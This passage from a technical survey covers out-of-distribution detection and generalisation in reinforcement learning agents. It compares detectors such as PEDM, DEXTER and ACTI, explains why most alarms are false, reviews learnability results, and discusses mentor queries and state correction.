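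They explain this by a property they call planning invariance, which means that a policy chooses the same action for a distant goal as for a suitable waypoint on the way there. They encourage this property with a network whose estimated distances obey the triangle inequality, so that going through a waypoint is never shorter than the direct distance. They prove that if such a policy is optimal for all nearby goals, it is optimal for all goals. The proof repeatedly doubles the distance, each time using a waypoint within the range already covered.

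In practice, the success rate falls each time the distance doubles. On a simpler navigation task, the best method kept about 80% of its success rate with each doubling, while methods with a simpler distance measure kept about 50%. At those rates, they would keep about 51% and 12.5% of their original success rates after three doublings.

The proof requires the policy to succeed at nearby goals from every starting state, so these results cover new combinations of start and goal but do not show that an agent can cope with states it has never visited. Planning invariance is also a kind of merging, since the agent treats a distant goal and a waypoint alike, but it works through the structure of the network and does not limit how many states the agent can distinguish.

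Evidence on network size is mixed. Jesson and Jiang (2024), in *Improving Generalization On The Procgen Benchmark With Simple Architectural Changes And Scale*, widened the convolutional layers of an agent's network and let it process several frames at once. The average gap to the best possible score on the Procgen games fell from 0.58 to 0.36. Both changes let the agent distinguish more situations, which would make generalisation worse if the agent treated each one separately. Wang and Bortkiewicz (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, report that networks with up to 1,024 layers improved performance on goal-reaching tasks by a factor of 2 to 50, though this improvement need not carry over to unseen states. Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that larger networks often do worse when agents learn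 from images. They attribute this mainly to the connection between the layers that process the image and the layers that follow.

Merging states into a small abstract set is one way to generalise, and it works very well when someone already knows which differences do not matter. Large networks can also generalise if their structure makes them respond alike to situations that call for the same action. Engineers can count the unseen abstract states in a table, but a network produces an output for every input, so they cannot tell from the output alone whether it is based on relevant experience.

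## Recognising an unseen state while acting

A neural network outputs an action in every state, even an unfamiliar one, so engineers may want a detector, a separate program that raises an alarm when the agent's situation is unfamiliar. Detecting an unseen state is a different problem from estimating the unseen mass. An estimate of 0.001 means that about one step in a thousand will be in an unseen state, but it does not identify which one. A robot with few possible states can determine with certainty whether its present state is unseen by looking it up in the log, even if nobody has estimated the unseen mass.

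Looking up whether a state has been seen before is useless with camera images, because almost every image is new. Detectors therefore score how unfamiliar the situation is and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Novelty scores made for exploration can work here, but most detectors for reinforcement learning were designed to detect changes in the environment or the sensors.

### Prediction error, disagreement and time series

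A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action. A large prediction error suggests that something has changed. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, used this idea in a detector called PEDM:

1. Run the trained policy for 50 episodes in the training environment and use 90% of the data to train five neural networks. Each network predicts a mean and a variance for every measurement in the next state.
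2. During later use, draw 200 possible next states from each network's prediction at every step, or 1,000 in total.
3. Compare each of them with the state that actually follows. The score is the smallest mean squared error.
4. Raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold chosen on the remaining 10% of the data.

Using the smallest error prevents alarms about ordinary randomness. When the warehouse robot drives toward the shelf, it ends up in the side corridor 5% of the time. A model that has learned these odds places about 50 of its 1,000 samples in the corridor, so arriving there gives a low score. The average error would be high because the other 950 or so samples are elsewhere.

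PEDM responds to how the state changes, whether or not the state is in the log. It can raise an alarm on the waxed floor even though every location is familiar, and it may raise none in the second hall if the robot moves there exactly as it does in the first.

Ensemble disagreement also uses several networks, but its score is the variance of their predictions. The score doesn't depend on the outcome, so it is available before the robot acts. However, the networks can agree and all be wrong. Suppose five networks predict that the robot will reach 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0 metres along the aisle, and it ends up at 3.0. The variance is only 0.004, while even the best prediction has a squared error of 0.81.

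Haider and colleagues compared the two scores by their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen disturbed step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Across four simulated control tasks, the AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.74 for the variance and from 0.85 to 0.96 for the smallest prediction error. They suspect the variance did worse because the networks often make the same overconfident mistakes.

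Both scores apply to a single step, so they can miss a long run of similar small errors, such as those caused by a smudge on a camera lens. Nasvytis and colleagues designed the detector DEXTER for such cases. It takes the last ten values of each measurement and calculates hundreds of features, such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. An isolation forest then splits the training data repeatedly at random values. A window of ten values counts as unusual if a few splits separate it from the rest.

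A second version, DEXTER+C, keeps a running total. At each step, it adds the amount by which the score exceeds its normal average, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. Suppose the normal average is 0.40 and a fault raises every score to 0.45. A single score of 0.45 might not be unusual, but the total grows by 0.05 per step and passes a threshold of 1 on the 21st step.

### What the benchmarks measure

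Researchers usually test a detector by introducing a fault that affects sensors, actions or physics partway through a simulated episode. These tests do not measure how well the detector recognises unseen states, because a fault can leave the agent in familiar states and the agent can reach an unseen state without any fault.

*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) presented an early benchmark for detecting changed dynamics, with a recurrent network's prediction error as the baseline. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) altered physical parameters or corrupted images, and ensembles did best of the three uncertainty methods it compared. Haider and colleagues added changes in body mass, external forces and altered actions. PEDM detected severe disturbances well but was close to chance on minor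 ones, which hardly affected the agent's reward.

Nasvytis and colleagues made the problem harder by keeping the strength of the noise constant and changing only its correlation over time. PEDM's average AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.59 in the three groups of tests, and DEXTER did best in 30 of 32 settings. Among the older disturbances, DEXTER was generally better at recognising the minor ones and PEDM the severe ones.

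*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) replaced DEXTER's 794 features per measurement with two: the average of the window and the similarity of its last value to the others. On correlated sensor noise, the average AUROC rose from 0.81 to about 0.86. On 20 of the older disturbances, DEXTER still scored slightly higher, at 0.79 against 0.76. Training took about 2 seconds instead of 20 minutes.

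The studies from 2023 to 2025 compared scores after the fault with scores before it in the same episode. This can be misleading because scores often drift during normal episodes. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) instead compared each score after the fault with the score at the same step of a matching fault-free episode. Under this comparison, the AUROC of one detector fell from 0.90 to 0.54.

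The same researchers then tested fifteen detectors in six environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. When they labelled the later part of fault-free episodes as faulty, eight of the detectors appeared to find a fault. They published the comparison in November 2026 as *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. These are some of its results with matched episodes:

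| Detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 20.6% | 46.4 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 34.5% | 27.1 |
| Distance from the average training state | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53.1 |

The delays are for a lower detection rate, with thresholds that give alarms on about 5% of normal steps.

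ACTI, the new detector, uses one model to predict the next state and another to predict the previous one. It compares their combined score with the normal value for that step of the episode and averages the result over the last 20 steps. The AUROC was not significantly different without the backward model, and alarms came about two steps earlier, so Mittag and colleagues recommend leaving it out. Averaging had a larger effect on the AUROC. For faults of medium strength, it raised the AUROC from 0.929 with single scores to 0.969, but also increased the delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps.

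Some faults remain hard to detect. When observations reached the detector a few steps late, ACTI's AUROC was only about 0.68 in two environments, because each late observation looked normal by itself.

One of the other detectors measures how far the current combination of state and action is from the training average, so it could recognise an unfamiliar place where everything moves as expected. Its AUROC was 0.862, and combining it with ACTI brought no improvement. But the four faults in the main comparison were noisy sensors, missing readings, an abrupt shift in the readings and a stuck actuator. None took the agent to a new place with normal physics, where this detector should help most.

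### Why most alarms are false

These tests contain equal numbers of normal and disturbed steps, but a well-trained agent seldom meets an unseen state. Suppose the unseen mass is 0.1%, and a detector raises an alarm on 95% of steps in unseen states and 5% of all other steps. Of 100,000 steps, 100 are in unseen states and cause 95 alarms. The other 99,900 cause 4,995 alarms. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms (1.9%) are real. In a test with equal numbers of both kinds of step, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

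In general, with unseen mass m, detection rate d and false-alarm rate f,

share of alarms that are real = md / (md + (1 − m)f).

For half the alarms to be real in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.095%. The best detector in the November 2026 comparison had a false-alarm rate of 12.8% at a 95% detection rate. If it did equally well on unseen states, only one alarm in 136 would be real.

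Requiring several alarms in a row can help greatly if visits to unseen states last several steps. Suppose engineers divide the log into groups of three steps, 0.1% of the groups consist entirely of unseen states, and the detector must raise an alarm on all three steps. If its errors were independent, the detection rate would fall to 86% and the false-alarm rate to 0.0125%, so 87% of the alarms would be real. In practice, errors on successive steps tend to occur together, which reduces the benefit. The detector would also miss any visit that lasts only one step.

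Engineers therefore need an estimate of the unseen mass to know how seriously to take an alarm. They could try to obtain it from the detector itself. If a share a of all steps causes alarms, solving for the unseen mass gives

m = (a − f)/(d − f).

With an alarm rate of 5.09%, this gives the correct value of 0.1%. But even a detector that recognises most unseen states can be a poor way to estimate how common they are. If the engineers believe that the false-alarm rate is 4.9% when it is really 5%, their estimate more than doubles, to 0.21%.

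### Alarms in time to prevent harm

An alarm can also be correct but come too late. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, studied a simulated robot arm that moves a box to a target and succeeds in 99% of normal episodes. They then made the box bigger, heavier or mobile, replaced it with a ball, or placed it near the edge of the table. They counted an accident when the object fell to the floor or dropped more than 10 cm onto the table.

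For each accident, they replayed the episode and stopped the arm at earlier and earlier steps until the accident no longer happened. With the heavy box, they had to stop it an average of 19 steps before the drop. With the moving box, stopping the arm could have prevented only 27 of 68 accidents, so even with a perfect detector, preventing the other 41 would have required a different response.

Three detectors recognised the changed environments with average AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.90. One measured the distance to recorded states, one used a recurrent network and the third was PEDM. With a fixed threshold, they raised an alarm in time to prevent an average of only 52% to 65% of accidents. A perfect detector would have prevented 84%, because stopping the arm could not have prevented the rest. The three detectors' false-alarm rates were 81% to 85%, because the researchers now counted an alarm as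 false if it was not needed to prevent an accident. With the ball, for example, the arm completed its task in 56 of 100 episodes. An alarm in any of those would have stopped a successful run, so it would have counted as false even though the object was unfamiliar.

### When detection can be learned

In the theory of detection, a learner trains only on independent samples of normal data and must find a rule that separates normal observations from anomalies. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024), which builds on work first published in 2022, derives a necessary condition for learning such a rule and proves that learning is impossible in several settings.

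The condition is that a single rule can do as well on normal data as the best rule for normal data alone, and as well on anomalies as the best rule for anomalies alone. Those two rules make no errors, because one can accept everything and the other can reject everything, so the single rule must make no errors on either kind of data. That is impossible if the two kinds overlap. Suppose the robot spends a quarter of its time in the aisle whether or not the floor is waxed. A detector that knows only the robot's location must either raise false alarms on a quarter of normal steps or miss a quarter of the steps on the waxed floor.

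Learning to detect out-of-distribution data can be impossible even when the normal and anomalous distributions do not overlap. The 2022 work proved this for rules of limited complexity and a sample size fixed in advance. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) showed that it remains impossible when the learner may use any rule and decide when it has enough data. This result covers the set of all pairs of non-overlapping distributions in a continuous space. The learner cannot tell from the sample whether a new observation is a normal one that the sample missed by chance or an anomaly that could never have occurred in training.

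If every anomaly is farther than a known distance τ from every normal observation, a detector that accepts only observations within τ of a recorded one never misses an anomaly. It raises a false alarm when a normal observation is farther than τ from every recorded one. The probability of this is Maurer's version of the unseen mass with r = τ, so the leave-one-out estimate of that mass also estimates the false-alarm rate. For the ten recorded positions in the aisle, a τ of 0.4 metres gives an estimate of 20%. If the states are discrete, the detector only checks whether a state is in the log, and its false-alarm rate is the ordinary training unseen mass.

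Garov and Chaudhuri prove that a fixed sample size is enough for all distributions with such a gap if the normal data lie within a region of limited diameter. Without that limit, the required sample size depends on the distribution. They obtain similar results without a gap if one of the two distributions has a sufficiently smooth density. For camera images, engineers have to find a distance measure under which the gap exists, and pixel distance may not be suitable.

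It is much easier to guarantee a low false-alarm rate alone. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Aljaafari et al., 2025) models transitions with an ensemble of generative networks and uses conformal prediction to flag unlikely ones. Standard conformal prediction ranks scores. Suppose engineers score 999 normal transitions not used for training and set the threshold at the 950th smallest score. The score of a new normal transition is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so it exceeds the threshold with probability at most 5%. This holds for any distribution and any score, however poor, if the transitions are independent draws. But this guarantee does not limit how many anomalies the detector misses, and successive steps of one trajectory are not independent.

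### Asking for help

A detector does not determine what the agent should do after an alarm. The agent could hand control to a person, but if 98% of alarms are false, that person will spend most of their time handling familiar states.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), Plaut and colleagues study an agent that can ask a mentor before it acts. Asking first matters when a mistake causes irreparable harm, because trial and error is then too dangerous. DAgger, described earlier, instead lets the agent act first and asks the expert afterwards.

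The agent's goal is to maximise the probability of never causing a catastrophe, which is the product of its chances of avoiding one at each step. A 99.9% chance per step leaves a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking for help on a fixed share of steps or almost certainly cause a catastrophe eventually.

Two assumptions change this. The mentor's policy must belong to a class that is learnable by ordinary online learning when mistakes are harmless. Applying the mentor's answer from one state in another must also add risk at most in proportion to the distance between the states. The agent can then act on its own if the mentor has chosen the same action in a state close enough to the current one, and ask otherwise. As the number of steps grows, both the share of steps on which it asks and its shortfall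 relative to the mentor approach zero.

The guarantee depends mainly on the assumption about similar states. Suppose the mentor tells the robot to drive forward when it is half a metre from a staircase. At the edge, the same action is disastrous. The assumption can still hold if the permitted risk rises steeply with distance, but the robot then has to ask the mentor at many more places. A successor paper from 2025 extends the approach to Markov decision processes where actions can have irreversible effects, and it also relies on a mentor and on transfer between similar states.

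### Steering back to familiar states

An agent can also learn in advance how to return to familiar states. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (2024), by Mao and colleagues, considers an agent that learns from a fixed log and later reaches states outside it. The basic technique, called state correction, has three steps:

1. Add a small disturbance to a recorded state, which creates a state that is probably not in the log.
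2. Use a learned dynamics model to predict where the policy's action would lead from there.
3. Adjust the policy so that the predicted next state resembles states in the log.

If the robot drives along the middle of the aisle in the log, training it from positions slightly to the left or right teaches it to return to the middle. The policy does this without an alarm, so there is no threshold to choose and no false alarms.

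An agent that returns to the nearest familiar state could end up in a dead end, because the log may contain many visits to one. Mao and colleagues therefore direct the agent toward familiar states with high value. Their method also discourages untried actions, without the separate penalty that earlier state-correction methods needed.

State correction relies on the dynamics model being accurate at the disturbed states, which lie just outside its training data. It also requires a way back to familiar states. If the disturbances in training moved the robot by at most 20 centimetres, there is no reason to expect the resulting policy to work in the second hall, where no single action leads to a familiar place.

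### Adding the new state to the model

Sometimes the agent should stay in an unseen state and learn about it. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025), by Zhu and colleagues, studies an agent that does not know in advance which states exist. The paper's model, an episodic Markov decision process with growing awareness, adds each new state when the agent first reaches it.

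Zhu and colleagues start the new state at the average value of the states the agent already knows, since the agent has no information about it. If the known states are worth 5, 4 and 3, the new state starts at 4. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, R-max would start it at 10 and VI-LCB at 0. The agent then updates the value using a form of Q-learning that learns action values from experience and gives a bonus to actions the agent has seldom tried.

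Zhu and colleagues prove a bound on regret, the total reward lost during learning compared with the best policy. The bound is competitive with those for methods that do not have to handle unknown states. The result assumes repeated episodes, in which the agent loses at most one episode's reward from a bad first visit and can learn from later visits. An irreparable accident in the new state would violate that assumption.

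The agent must also recognise when it has returned to a state. If its observations are camera images, engineers would first have to decide which images count as the same state.
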